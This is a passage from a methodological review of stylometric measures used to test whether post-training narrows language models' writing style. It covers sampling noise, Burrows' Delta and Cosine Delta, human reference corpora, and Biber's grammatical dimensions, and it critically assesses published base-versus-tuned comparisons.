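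Models also sometimes copy from the prompt or reproduce text from their training data, and an attribution method would then count a human author's style as the model's. Karouzos and colleagues searched post-training data for 13-token sequences from their test prompts. The same kind of search can find copied passages in generated texts, but it can cover the training data only if the developer has published it.

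### Text length and sampling noise

Suppose that "the" makes up 6% of the words a model writes in the long run. Its share in any one text will differ from 6% by chance. If each word were an independent draw, the standard error in a text of $n$ words would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{n}},$$

which is 1.06 percentage points for 500 words and 0.34 for 5,000. Real words aren't independent, since "the" almost never follows "the" and a word like "I" comes in bursts, so these figures are only approximate.

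This noise makes short texts look more varied than they are. Suppose a base model's texts are 250 words long and the tuned model's are 1,000, and the underlying rate of "the" has a standard deviation of half a percentage point in both. The observed variance is the real variance plus the noise, which is 0.25 + 2.26 = 2.51 for the base model and 0.25 + 0.56 = 0.81 for the tuned model. The ratio of tuned to base variance is 0.32, which looks like a severe collapse even though the underlying variation is the same.

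Using samples of equal length corrects this. Cutting every text to 250 words, for example, brings the expected ratio back to 1, but the noise remains and can now hide a real collapse. If the tuned model completely stopped varying its use of "the", the ratio would fall only to 0.90 at 250 words, compared with 0.31 at 5,000 words.

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that length did not explain their results because tasks with similar answer lengths differed greatly in variety. But they averaged these figures over all 13 models, so the comparison can't show whether the base model's answers were shorter or longer than the tuned models' answers to the same prompts.

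Authorship researchers have long known that attribution is unreliable for short texts. In the best-known test, Maciej Eder repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from texts by known authors. According to *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of the field, Eder found in 2015 that reliable attribution needed about 5,000 words for novels in English and three other languages, and about 2,500 for Latin prose. Results below 3,000 words were "disastrous", and at 1,000 words more than 60% of attributions were wrong. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) is slightly more favorable, finding that function words in a 1,000-word text can suggest the author but cannot settle the question.

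Most chatbot answers are far shorter than Eder's minimum of 5,000 words. But that minimum is for judging a single text. A study of collapse compares hundreds of texts, so it can estimate a model's average style well even if each text is short. Spread is harder to estimate because the noise in each text adds to it. One solution is to join ten 500-word answers to the same prompt into one 5,000-word sample. This gives a good estimate of spread across prompts but averages away most of the spread among repeated answers.

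Another is to drop words that the texts are too short to measure. *Stylometry for Noisy Medieval Data* (2020) did this for a manuscript of saints' lives, using the formula

$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{z}{e}\right)^2$$

for the number of words needed to estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $e$. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, estimating the 6% rate of "the" to within half a point takes about 8,700 words.

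### Author biographies in the prompt

The prompt can change how varied the texts are as much as post-training might. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, had GPT-5 write opening chapters of literary novels. The average similarity between chapters was 0.682 with a one-line request and 0.580 with a longer prompt that included an imaginary author's biography. Prize-nominated novels by humans scored 0.635, so the chapters written with biographies appeared more varied than the human books.

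The longer prompt also included a planning step and instructions about quality and originality, which Wilkens did not test separately, so the biographies may not explain the whole drop in similarity. The two figures also measure different kinds of spread, since 0.682 describes repeated answers to the same one-line request, while 0.580 describes answers to prompts with 233 different biographies. Chapters that shared a biography had an average similarity of 0.71, slightly higher than with the one-line request. The biographies seem to have given GPT-5 many starting points without making the chapters written from any one biography more varied.

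The figures also don't isolate style. Wilkens used a general text embedding with an instruction to attend to content, form and style, and describes it as capturing style, topic and broad narrative form. An author from a military family in Portsmouth and one from a farm in Ohio will probably write about different things, which is enough to lower the similarity even if their styles are identical. Wilkens also averaged the embeddings over whole novels for the human authors but used single chapters from GPT-5. Averaging smooths out differences, so it may have made the human books look more alike.

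The experiment had no base model, so it is not evidence about the effects of post-training. It does show that a comparison of base and tuned models must give both models the same biographies or give neither any.

### Which models allow a before-and-after comparison

Few developers release both the base model and the checkpoints between post-training stages.

| Models | Public base model | Public checkpoints between post-training stages |
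|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes | After SFT and after DPO |
| Tülu 3 | Yes (Meta's Llama 3.1) | After SFT and after DPO |
| Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Yes | No |
| Pythia, GPT-Neo | Yes | None, as these are base models only |
| GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | No | No |

Olmo 3 allows the most detailed comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues used 13 of its checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

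Outsiders can measure how varied a closed model's texts are and how much they differ from human writing and from other models' texts. Without access to the base model, however, they can't measure any loss of variety from post-training. If Claude's stories vary less than human ones, the cause could be post-training, the pretraining data or instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Chat services also apply the chat template automatically, so researchers can't test the model without it.

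OpenAI once offered a base model, davinci-002, but withdrew it in early 2025. Milička and colleagues prioritized closed models because these often become unavailable, but the original GPT-3 was already gone. Any claim that post-training narrowed a particular closed model's style is therefore an inference from open models. Most of these are much smaller, and their developers may have trained them quite differently.

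## Comparing function words with Burrows' Delta

Mosteller and Wallace fitted a probability model to each word in their analysis. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed Delta, a much simpler measure of the distance between texts. It has become one of the most widely used measures in authorship research. Delta needs only word counts, so a researcher can run it on thousands of model outputs and check by hand which words account for a large distance between two texts.

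### Calculating Delta

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a reference corpus of comparable texts and list its most frequent words, usually between 100 and 1,000 of them.
2. Calculate the rate of each word in every reference text, then the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those rates.
3. Calculate the rates $f$ of the same words in the texts to be compared, and turn each into a z-score, $z = (f - \mu)/\sigma$. A z-score of 2 means that the text uses the word two standard deviations more often than the reference texts do on average.
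4. For each word, take the difference between the two texts' z-scores and ignore its sign. Delta is the average of these differences over all $n$ words:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert z_i(A) - z_i(B) \rvert.$$

Step 3 standardises the word rates because very common words vary more in absolute terms, and a handful of them would otherwise determine the result. The rate of "the" can easily differ by a percentage point between two novels, while the rate of "upon" might differ by a few hundredths of a point.

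Here is an example with only three words. All rates are per 100 words.

| | "the" | "of" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mean | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Reference standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Text A | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Text B | 5.5 | 3.25 | 3.0 |
| z-score of A | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| z-score of B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference, ignoring sign | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The differences add up to 2.5, so Delta is 2.5 / 3 = 0.83.

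Burrows designed Delta for attribution. *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, a conference abstract by Sterling Stuart Stein and Shlomo Argamon, describes the task as finding the most likely author of an unlabelled text, given training texts by several known authors. The analyst chooses the author whose texts have the lowest Delta from the unlabelled text.

### Cosine Delta

A popular variant, Cosine Delta, keeps the z-scores but compares the directions of the two lists:

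$$\Delta_{\cos}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i z_i(A)\, z_i(B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i(A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i z_i(B)^2}}.$$

Cosine Delta is 0 if two texts overuse and underuse the same words in the same proportions, about 1 if their patterns are unrelated, and 2 if they are opposite. In the example, the products of the z-scores are −0.25, 0.5 and −0.25, which add up to zero, so Cosine Delta is 1.

In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) investigated why this variant often identifies authors better. They varied the scaling of the word rates and the distance formula separately and counted correct attributions. The decisive factor was rescaling each text's vector of z-scores to the same length, which the cosine does automatically. They concluded that authorship shows mainly in the pattern of deviations across the frequent words, and much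 less in the size of those deviations.

Suppose the author of text A writes another text with the same habits, but stronger, so that its z-scores are 1.0, 2.0 and −1.0. Burrows' Delta between A and this new text is 0.67, not much less than the 0.83 between A and B. Cosine Delta is 0, which is more useful for identifying the author.

Cosine Delta ignores the size of the deviations, which is a drawback for measuring stylistic collapse. If post-training pulled all of a model's texts halfway towards the human average, every z-score would halve, and so would every Burrows' Delta between the texts. Cosine Delta would not change, because the directions of the z-score vectors would stay the same.

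Cosine Delta can also make a shift in style look like a loss of spread. For example, human texts might vary around the human average with a standard deviation of 1 on every word, while a model's texts vary just as much around a point one standard deviation away on every word. If there are many words and they vary independently, the typical Cosine Delta is about 1 between two human texts but about 0.5 between two model texts, because the model's texts all deviate from the human average in a common direction. The model appears half as varied even though its spread is the same. Burrows' original formula does not have this problem, so it is better for measuring spread.

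Cosine Delta does not always tell sources apart better than Burrows' Delta. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) tested several versions of Delta on human and machine-written Russian diaries. They scored each version with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the true groups are recovered exactly and about 0 at chance level. Burrows' Delta on the 1,000 most frequent words scored 0.53, while Cosine Delta on the same words scored 0.12. Cosine Delta on three-word sequences did best, at 0.70. They chose this version by comparing scores on the same diaries, so 0.70 is probably somewhat optimistic, although the version also separated human from machine-written texts in a second Russian dataset.

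### Why the reference should be a fixed corpus of human writing

In Burrows' formula the reference means cancel out, which leaves

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert f_i(A) - f_i(B) \rvert}{\sigma_i}.$$

The reference corpus affects Delta only through the choice of words to compare and the standard deviations of their frequencies. If these standard deviations halve in the worked example, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2, Delta doubles from 0.83 to 1.67 even though neither text has changed.

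This can easily happen when researchers standardise word frequencies using the texts they are comparing. Suppose the collection contains three model texts for every human one, and the model texts all use each word at exactly the human average rate. Each word's variance across the collection is then a quarter of its variance across the human texts, and its standard deviation is half. Delta can also be too small, because a model whose average lies far from the human one makes the pooled standard deviations larger.

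Standardising the base model's texts and the tuned model's texts separately is even worse. Every word's frequency then has a standard deviation of 1 within each set, so the two models will seem about equally varied no matter how much tuning has narrowed the style.

Using one pooled reference for both models does not fix the problem, because the same pair of models can still show a moderate or a severe collapse depending on which texts the reference contains. This happens when the standard deviations of different words shrink by different amounts. For example, the rates of two words might each have a standard deviation of 1 in human texts and in the base model's texts, but standard deviations of 1 and 0.2 in the tuned model's texts. With the human reference, the tuned model's average Delta is 0.6 times the base model's. With the tuned model's own texts as the reference, the ratio is 0.33,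 because differences in the second word's rate are divided by 0.2 instead of 1 and so count five times as much.

The solution is to calculate the word list, means and standard deviations once, from a corpus of human writing in the same genre, and use them for every model. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya instead drew their word list from all eleven of their collections, eight of which came from language models, so phrases the models used often helped determine what the researchers counted.

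The analyst should also cut the reference texts to the length of the model texts. If the standard deviation of 1.0 for "the" comes from whole novels, it includes almost no sampling noise. In a 500-word answer, noise alone has a standard deviation of about 1.06 points, so two answers from a model with no variation in its use of "the" would look as different as two typical novels.

### Mean pairwise Delta

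Delta compares two texts, and a study of collapse needs a figure for a whole set. The simplest is the mean pairwise Delta. For $m$ texts by one model,

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} \Delta(i,j),$$

which is just the average Delta over all pairs. For example, suppose a base model wrote texts A and B above and also a text C, with rates of 7.0, 2.5 and 2.4. The three Deltas are 0.83 (A and B), 1.00 (A and C) and 1.50 (B and C), which average 1.11. If three texts by the tuned model on the same prompts have Deltas of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their average is 0.40. The tuned model has about 36% of the base model's spread.

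A fixed human reference also makes Delta values interpretable. If word rates follow a bell curve, two texts drawn at random from the reference corpus differ by an average of $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13, standard deviations. A model with a mean pairwise Delta of 1.13 is therefore about as varied as the human corpus, and one that scores 0.56 is about half as varied. The human figure will be lower if the list includes words that most of the texts don't contain, so calculating it from the corpus is safer than assuming 1.13. A single author would also score lower, because the human figure includes differences between many writers.

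The analyst should calculate separate averages for pairs of answers to the same prompt and pairs of answers to different prompts. With 50 prompts and 20 answers to each, there are 9,500 same-prompt pairs and 490,000 different-prompt pairs. An overall average would almost entirely reflect differences between prompts, so a model that gave nearly the same answer each time it saw a prompt could still appear varied.

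To estimate how much of a model's score is sampling noise, the analyst can make as many artificial texts as there are real ones, each consisting of 500 words drawn at random from all of the model's output. These texts differ only by chance, so their mean pairwise Delta is roughly the score that noise alone produces. If the tuned model's real texts score no higher than its artificial ones, they are too short to show whether the model still varies its function words.

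Unlike a style embedding, Burrows' Delta lets the analyst break the result down word by word. If half of the fall in spread came from "I", "you" and "she", the tuned model might only be using the same narrator more often. A fall that came evenly from prepositions and conjunctions would be better evidence of a change in style.

Like other average distances, mean pairwise Delta does not count styles, so a Vendi score calculated from the same z-scores would complement it.

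*Creative Priming* (2026) collected 64 responses to each prompt from several versions of a method for making Qwen3 8B more creative. To check whether a method had changed the model's style as well as its ideas, it pooled the function words from all of that method's responses and compared their distribution with the ordinary model's. This comparison measures a shift in the average, but pooling removes the differences between individual responses.

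*Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) also measured shift, using Burrows' Delta between human texts and versions rewritten by programs designed to protect the writer's privacy. A paraphraser built on GPT-2 moved texts further from the originals than a program built on a model that reads the words on both sides of each gap. The paper attributes this partly to the paraphraser having picked up the regular style of its training data. If many people's texts all moved towards that style, they would also become more alike. Checking this would require comparing the mean pairwise Delta among the texts before and after rewriting, because Delta from the originals only measures how far each text moved.

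### Imitations of known authors

Early work on Delta and language models tested whether a model could pass for a particular writer. *GPT-3 vs. Delta* (Rebora, 2023) tested this for GPT-3 and ten English novelists, including Charles Dickens, George Eliot and H. G. Wells, using Cosine Delta and the 150 most frequent words. As a baseline, Rebora split one book by each novelist into 5,000-word samples, 345 in all, and compared them with two other books by each. Cosine Delta matched 83.5% of the samples to the right author.

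Rebora then asked four versions of GPT-3 for imitations, using four prompts and two temperatures. The answers averaged only 330 tokens, so Rebora joined roughly 18 of them to make each sample. Delta attributed only 16.8% of the samples to the novelist that GPT-3 was imitating, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten novelists. The largest version reached 25%. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate only from about 14% to 19%.

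The GPT-3 samples also tended to group together, whichever novelist they imitated. This is only weak evidence that GPT-3 can reach a narrow range of styles. Modern prose probably differs from nineteenth-century prose in many common words, so all of GPT-3's samples would deviate from the novels in a similar direction, and Cosine Delta assigns small distances to such texts even if they vary a good deal. Joining 18 short answers also averages out most of the variation between them.

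To find the words responsible, Rebora looked for those whose z-scores varied least among the GPT-3 samples. GPT-3 used all the distinctive words less often than the novelists did. These words included "might" for all four versions, and "not" and "should" for the largest one. Rebora suggests that GPT-3 wrote in a more assertive tone and avoided complex constructions. The same technique could show which words a tuned model has stopped varying.

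In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) found that classifiers could still easily detect newer models' imitations of two poets and two politicians. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers did not use Delta, and a text can be easy to detect without being uniform. But the data include a rare comparison between a model and a single person. Walt Whitman's 300 poems contain about 7,400 different words, while Claude's 300 imitations, with a similar total length, contain only about 3,300. The comparison measures vocabulary rather than function words, and some of the gap may come from the keywords Alsadhan used to set the topics.

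Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026), in *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, ran a larger experiment in French. They took 744 passages by 22 novelists and had five models summarise each passage, then write a new story in the novelist's style based on the summary. They compared frequent words using TF-IDF, a weighting that reduces the influence of words found in most texts, whereas Delta gives every word on the list equal weight after standardising. They then attributed each text to an author using its five nearest neighbours.

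Attribution using the 100 most frequent words was correct for 73% of the human passages but only 29% of the imitations. With the 5,000 most frequent words, it was correct for 89% and 86%. The gap probably narrowed because a list that long contains many content words, and imitations of the same novelist shared characters and settings.

Pawłowski and Walkowiak conclude that the models write as though a single mind were attempting many voices. However, a low attribution rate may arise either because the imitations of different novelists are too similar or because the imitations of each novelist vary too much to form a recognisable group. Their own distances partly support the second explanation. With 500 words, the average distance from a text to its nearest neighbour by the same author was 0.37 for the human passages and between 0.38 and 0.49 for the five models. The models' texts were more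 scattered within each author than the real ones, whereas a simple collapse would be expected to make them less scattered.

Some of this scatter comes from the design of the experiment. When a story was too short, the researchers asked the model for a longer one, and the stories from this second request formed a separate cluster. The human passages were also more likely to group together, because about ten came from each novel and a novelist usually keeps to one style within a book. Still, the result suggests that failed imitations are not enough to infer a narrow range of styles. An analyst should report the distances both between imitations of different authors and between imitations of the same author.

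### Stories and essays

*Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) provides the best-known evidence from Delta that models write uniformly. Its stories come from a public dataset by Nina Beguš, which has 250 stories by crowdsourced writers, 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 50 by Llama 3 70B. Every story continues one of two prompts in which a person creates an artificial human, and either the creator or someone else falls in love with it.

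O'Sullivan calculated Burrows' Delta between each pair of stories using the 100 most frequent words, then drew a tree diagram and a two-dimensional map of the results. The human stories were widely spread, while each model's stories formed a compact group. GPT-4's group was tighter than GPT-3.5's, and a few GPT-3.5 stories appeared among the human ones.

This fits the complaint that chatbots all sound the same, and the contrast is large enough to be visible on a plot. But it is weak evidence about post-training, for several reasons:

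- There is no base model. GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 in its size, pretraining data and post-training, so the tighter group could have many causes.
- The human stories come from a crowd, so each model is up against many writers and not one person.
- With only two prompts, the results mostly concern spread among repeated answers, not spread across prompts.
- The prompts asked for stories of 150 to 500 words. The hundredth most common word in English appears roughly once per thousand words, so most of the stories would not contain it even once. Chance has a large effect on Delta at this length, and it affects the human stories more if they include more very short ones.
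- O'Sullivan judged how tight the groups were from the plots and gives no average Delta for any of them.

The subject of the stories may also affect the results. If GPT-4 nearly always made the creator a man and the creation a woman, the rates of "he" and "she" would each vary little from story to story. Delta would count this as a similarity of style, although it comes from the plot.

The stories and O'Sullivan's scripts are public, so other researchers could address some of these problems fairly easily. They could cut all the stories to the same length, remove pronouns from the word list, standardise word frequencies against a separate set of human fiction and report the mean pairwise Delta for each group. Adding a base model and a single-author baseline would require new texts.

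*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) chose words and topics more carefully. It compared 50 college essays and 50 Wikipedia entries by people with 100 essays and 100 entries by ChatGPT on matching topics. From the 100 most frequent words in the whole collection, it kept only the 27 function words. It analysed their rates with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of words that vary most between texts, rather than Delta. The traits that distinguished ChatGPT's texts are evidence of a shift from human writing.

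Its design could also be used to study how much a model's style varies between tasks. One could calculate the mean Delta between ChatGPT's essays and its Wikipedia entries, then compare it with the mean Delta between human essays and human Wikipedia entries. A smaller Delta for ChatGPT would mean that its use of function words changes less with the task than people's does. Running the same test on a base model and its tuned version would show whether post-training reduced this variation.

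### Has anyone tried Delta on matched base and tuned models?

No published study seems to have applied Delta to a base model and its tuned version. Li and colleagues compared base and tuned models with other measures of style, as did *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. The experiment would take little work, since Olmo 3's checkpoints are public and Delta only requires counting words.

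Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write like the Russian diarist Mikhail Prishvin. They trained one version to imitate his entries with a LoRA adapter, which changes less than 1% of a model's parameters. Burrows' Delta could not distinguish this version's entries from his real ones, even though many of the generated entries were partly nonsense. They trained another version with DPO, using Prishvin's entries as the preferred responses and other people's entries as the rejected ones. This version failed to pick up his style, and even the simplest form of Delta detected it easily.

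The experiment shows that a model can match someone's function words while writing badly, so a wide spread in Delta doesn't guarantee good prose. It doesn't establish that imitation preserves a human style and preference tuning destroys it, because the preferences concerned a particular diarist and have little in common with the judgements of helpfulness that developers use to train chatbots. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya also didn't generate diaries with the original Mistral 7B, and they measured how well the sources separated, not how much each one varied.

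*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* compared four base models with their tuned versions, but it counted 24 conspicuous features, such as semicolons, Markdown headers and the phrase "delve into". For each feature, it divided the model's rate by the rate in a human corpus, then averaged the ratios. After tuning, the average rose from 8.1 to 104.6 for OLMo 1B, from 4.0 to 10.9 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 2.9 to 7.0 for Mistral 7B, but fell from 12.4 to 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. None of the changes was statistically significant, and the study concludes that alignment training does not make the distortion worse.

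That conclusion goes too far, because a test can fail to detect even a large difference when a few features dominate the average. The tuned OLMo model used headers about 2,100 times as often as the human corpus, and this one feature accounts for 87 of the 104.6 points. The ratios also come from each model's overall rates, so they measure how far its style shifted, not how much its texts vary.

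## Comparing grammar and register

Burrows' Delta can show that a tuned model's style has changed, but the words responsible are often hard to interpret. A higher rate of "that" could come from relative clauses ("the house that burned"), reported thoughts ("she knew that he lied") or pointing ("that house"). Grammatical profiles count the constructions instead, so they describe a change in terms a reader would recognise, such as more abstract nouns and fewer contractions. However, a program has to label the grammar of every sentence first, and it makes mistakes, probably more of them on the fragments and garbled passages that base models tend to produce.

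### Biber's features and dimensions

Most of this work uses a list of 67 features that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. Biber studied how English varies by register, the kind of situation a text belongs to, such as a phone call or a news report. The features include verb tenses, types of pronoun, passives, kinds of subordinate clause and average word length. Biber measured them in 23 registers and found six main dimensions using factor analysis, which identifies groups of features that rise and fall together.

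| Dimension | One pole | Other pole | Typical of the first pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions, "you", verbs of thinking |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she" |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | "Which" clauses, nominalisations |
| 4 | Overtly persuasive | Neutral | Infinitives, "will", "must" |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives |
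| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated in advance | "That" clauses after verbs |

Nominalisations are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development".

On dimension 1, the sentence "I don't think you'll like it, but I guess we could try" is near the involved pole because it has two contractions and two verbs of thinking, and leaves out "that" twice. "The committee's rejection of the proposal followed a lengthy assessment of regional transport costs" is near the informational pole because it has six nouns in fourteen words and no pronouns.

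To score a text on a dimension, the analyst usually turns each feature's rate into a z-score, then adds the z-scores for the positive pole and subtracts those for the negative pole. The total is easy to read but can hide changes that cancel out. For example, the past tense and present participial clauses ("leaning on the gate, she waited") both count towards the narrative pole. Nieth and colleagues found that tuned models mostly used the past tense less than people did and participial clauses more. A model could therefore get a typical narrative score even though its narration is grammatically unusual, so the separate features are worth reporting as well as the dimensions.

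### How tuning shifts grammar

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison. The researchers took 12,000 human texts, including academic writing, news, fiction, speech and film scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage and asked each to write 500 more words in the same style. They then compared the output with the second human passage, so that the texts were closely matched in topic, register and author. All six models gave usable output for 8,290 of the texts.

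The tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate, and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. GPT-4o used participial clauses the most, at 5.3 times the human rate. It also used "that" clauses as subjects 2.6 times as often as people did, but passives that don't name the agent about half as often. These habits make the prose dense and noun-heavy, even when the models were continuing an informal passage.

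The text from the base versions of Llama 3 was much closer to human writing. A linear classifier told the two apart with about 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For the tuned models, the accuracy was well over 90%. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama had similar styles, so size doesn't seem to be the cause. Comparing each tuned Llama model with its own base gives good evidence that post-training caused the shift in that family. GPT-4o has no public base model, so its shift could have started before post-training.

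Reinhart and colleagues also conclude that tuning limits a model's ability to imitate other styles. Average rates can't establish that, because they measure how far a model's style has shifted rather than how much it varies.

Milička and colleagues used a similar design for AI Brown, which contains model continuations of 500 passages from BE21, a corpus of British English. After the 500-word prompt, the remaining 1,500 words or so of each passage serve as the human reference. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, they scored the continuations by 16 models on Biber's six dimensions. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the scores of the first and second parts of a human text, and $m$ the score of the model's continuation. The shift on dimension $d$ is

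$$b_d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(h_{2,d} - m_d)}{\operatorname{SE}(h_{2,d} - h_{1,d})}.$$

The denominator reflects how much a human text changes between its own two parts, and some dimensions are much less stable than others. On dimension 1, the second parts of the human texts scored 1.5 points lower on average than the first parts. A single overall score for each model combines the six shifts:

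$$B = \sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \dots + b_6^2}.$$

These numbers make the differences look larger than they are, because SE is a standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average over all the texts. With 500 texts, it is about 22 times smaller than the standard deviation of the differences for single texts. If a model's continuations score 10 points below the human ones on dimension 1, and the difference between the two parts of a human text has a standard deviation of 9 points, the shift is about 25 SE, even though the gap is only slightly larger than the standard deviation.

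Most of the models shifted in the same directions, towards informational, explicit and non-abstract prose. Dimension 3 was the hardest to reproduce, which fits the results from Reinhart and colleagues, since nominalisations are typical of the explicit end of that dimension. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing. Its overall shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also matched the human texts very well, especially on dimension 3, though its shifts on dimensions 1, 2 and 4 were still statistically significant. The tuned version of Llama followed the human texts less closely than its base model.

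Sampling temperature had no systematic effect. A model's texts at temperatures of 0 and 1 usually had similar average profiles, so temperature is unlikely to explain the gap between base and tuned models here.

The Czech half of the experiment used 676 texts and a separate set of eight dimensions, which Cvrček and others had derived from 137 features of Czech in earlier work. The shifts were much larger than in English. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall score of nearly 40, only slightly below the scores of the worst models in English. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the larger numbers of texts and dimensions in Czech would raise $B$ by about a third for equally good imitations, but that is too little to explain the gap. The Czech results provide little evidence about post-training, since neither davinci-002 nor Llama 3.1 405B produced usable Czech text. Poor Czech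 could come from a lack of Czech in the pretraining data.

More recent models also have unusual grammar. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, checked nine of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for constructions that psychologists have linked to slow reading. All nine used rare word sequences more often than people did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail."

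To separate style from content, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording, so if a construction becomes rarer, the model had used it where an alternative was available. The effects were small or absent for the Olmo 3 base model, larger for the Instruct model and largest for the reasoning model. Machine translation favours common phrasing, so human prose would probably change as well. The differences within the Olmo family are therefore more informative than the size of any one effect. The Instruct and reasoning models are separate products of post-training, so the order of the effects doesn't show which training stage caused them. Newer models also don't always move further from plain prose. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

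### Does grammar become less varied?

These results all concern shift, and a large shift can leave spread unchanged. In the benchmark, GPT-3.5's style changed a lot when it was given the long system prompt that ChatGPT used at the time, but it changed fairly evenly across genres, so the genres did not become much more alike.

The benchmark is also the only one of these grammar studies with direct evidence of stylistic collapse. In a plot of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, some of the tuned model's texts cluster at around −30 on dimension 1 and 7.5 on dimension 4, which means they are extremely informational and quite persuasive. These texts continue different human passages, so the clustering is consistent with a loss of stylistic variation across prompts.

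This evidence is limited, though. The researchers describe these texts as complete failures of imitation, but they don't report how many there were or how much the variance fell. A model that sometimes abandoned the passage to write a generic report would produce the same cluster, even if its other texts were as varied as before. The instructions may also have contributed, because only the tuned model had to write at least 5,000 words.

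The generated texts and detailed scores are public, so anyone could test this further. Besides comparing variances, one could fit a line that predicts the model's score on a dimension from the human continuation's score. If the human texts score −20, 0 and 20 and the model's texts score −15, −10 and −5, the slope is 0.25, so the model preserves only a quarter of the difference between the texts. If the model shifted every score by the same amount, the slope would be 1. Single passages are noisy, so even the slope between the two parts of the human texts would be below 1, and that slope is the right baseline for the model's.

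Another comparison in the benchmark seems to show the spread across genres increasing instead. Between GPT-3.5's completion mode and its chat mode, informational genres stayed roughly where they were, while fiction moved even further from them on the first two dimensions. The benchmark treats the completion version as a base model in places, but Milička and colleagues note in their description of AI Brown that this version was instruction-tuned too. The comparison is therefore between two tuned versions and doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

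Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, set out to measure variety itself. They had models write the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words. A detailed formal grammar of English then identified the constructions in each sentence and the grammatical type of each word, such as a verb that takes a noun as its object. If $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$, the two indices they borrowed from ecology are

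$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The first is the Shannon index, which uses the same formula as the logarithm of the Vendi score. The second is the Simpson index, the chance that two constructions drawn at random are different. It gives less weight to rare constructions than the Shannon index does.

People used the most varied constructions, followed by base models from 2023 and then tuned models from 2025. For word types, however, the 2023 base models were more varied than people, so some of the later fall may have brought models towards the human level before they dropped below it. Human news writing hardly changed between the two periods, so a change in journalism is an unlikely explanation.

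Gude and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning narrowed the models' range. But the two groups of models differ in much more than tuning.

| | 2023 models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | None | Instruction-tuned |
| Families | LLaMA, Falcon, Mistral | Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral, GPT-4o |
| Prompt | Headline and three words | The same, with a journalist's role and format rules |
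| Average sentence | 18–19 tokens | 26–30 tokens |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 35–39% | 1–4% |

Short sentences nearly disappeared, which could by itself remove many constructions. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a single paragraph of two or three sentences. A lack of quotations may be another cause, since GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone and the pronouns "I", "you" and "we" were much more typical of the older models. Quoted speech brings conversational grammar into a news story, so a model that avoids inventing quotations would score lower even if its own prose were just as varied.

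For sentences of similar length (36 to 40 tokens), the grammar program took an average of 17 to 25 seconds for the newer models and 24 to 30 for the older ones. The newer models' sentences therefore seem more regular, although differences between model generations and families could also explain this. Qwen 2.5's base models are public, so having them write the same paragraphs would be a much better test of the effect of tuning.

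Even a matched comparison with these indices would not quite measure stylistic collapse, because they pool the constructions from all the texts. If one model uses two constructions equally often in every text, and another uses only the first in half its texts and only the second in the rest, both have a Shannon index of 0.69 and a Simpson index of 0.5, but only the second model varies from text to text. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) measured the average distance between the grammatical trees of sentences from many texts, and this average has a similar problem. Calculating each construction's share of each text, and then the variance of those shares across texts, would avoid it.

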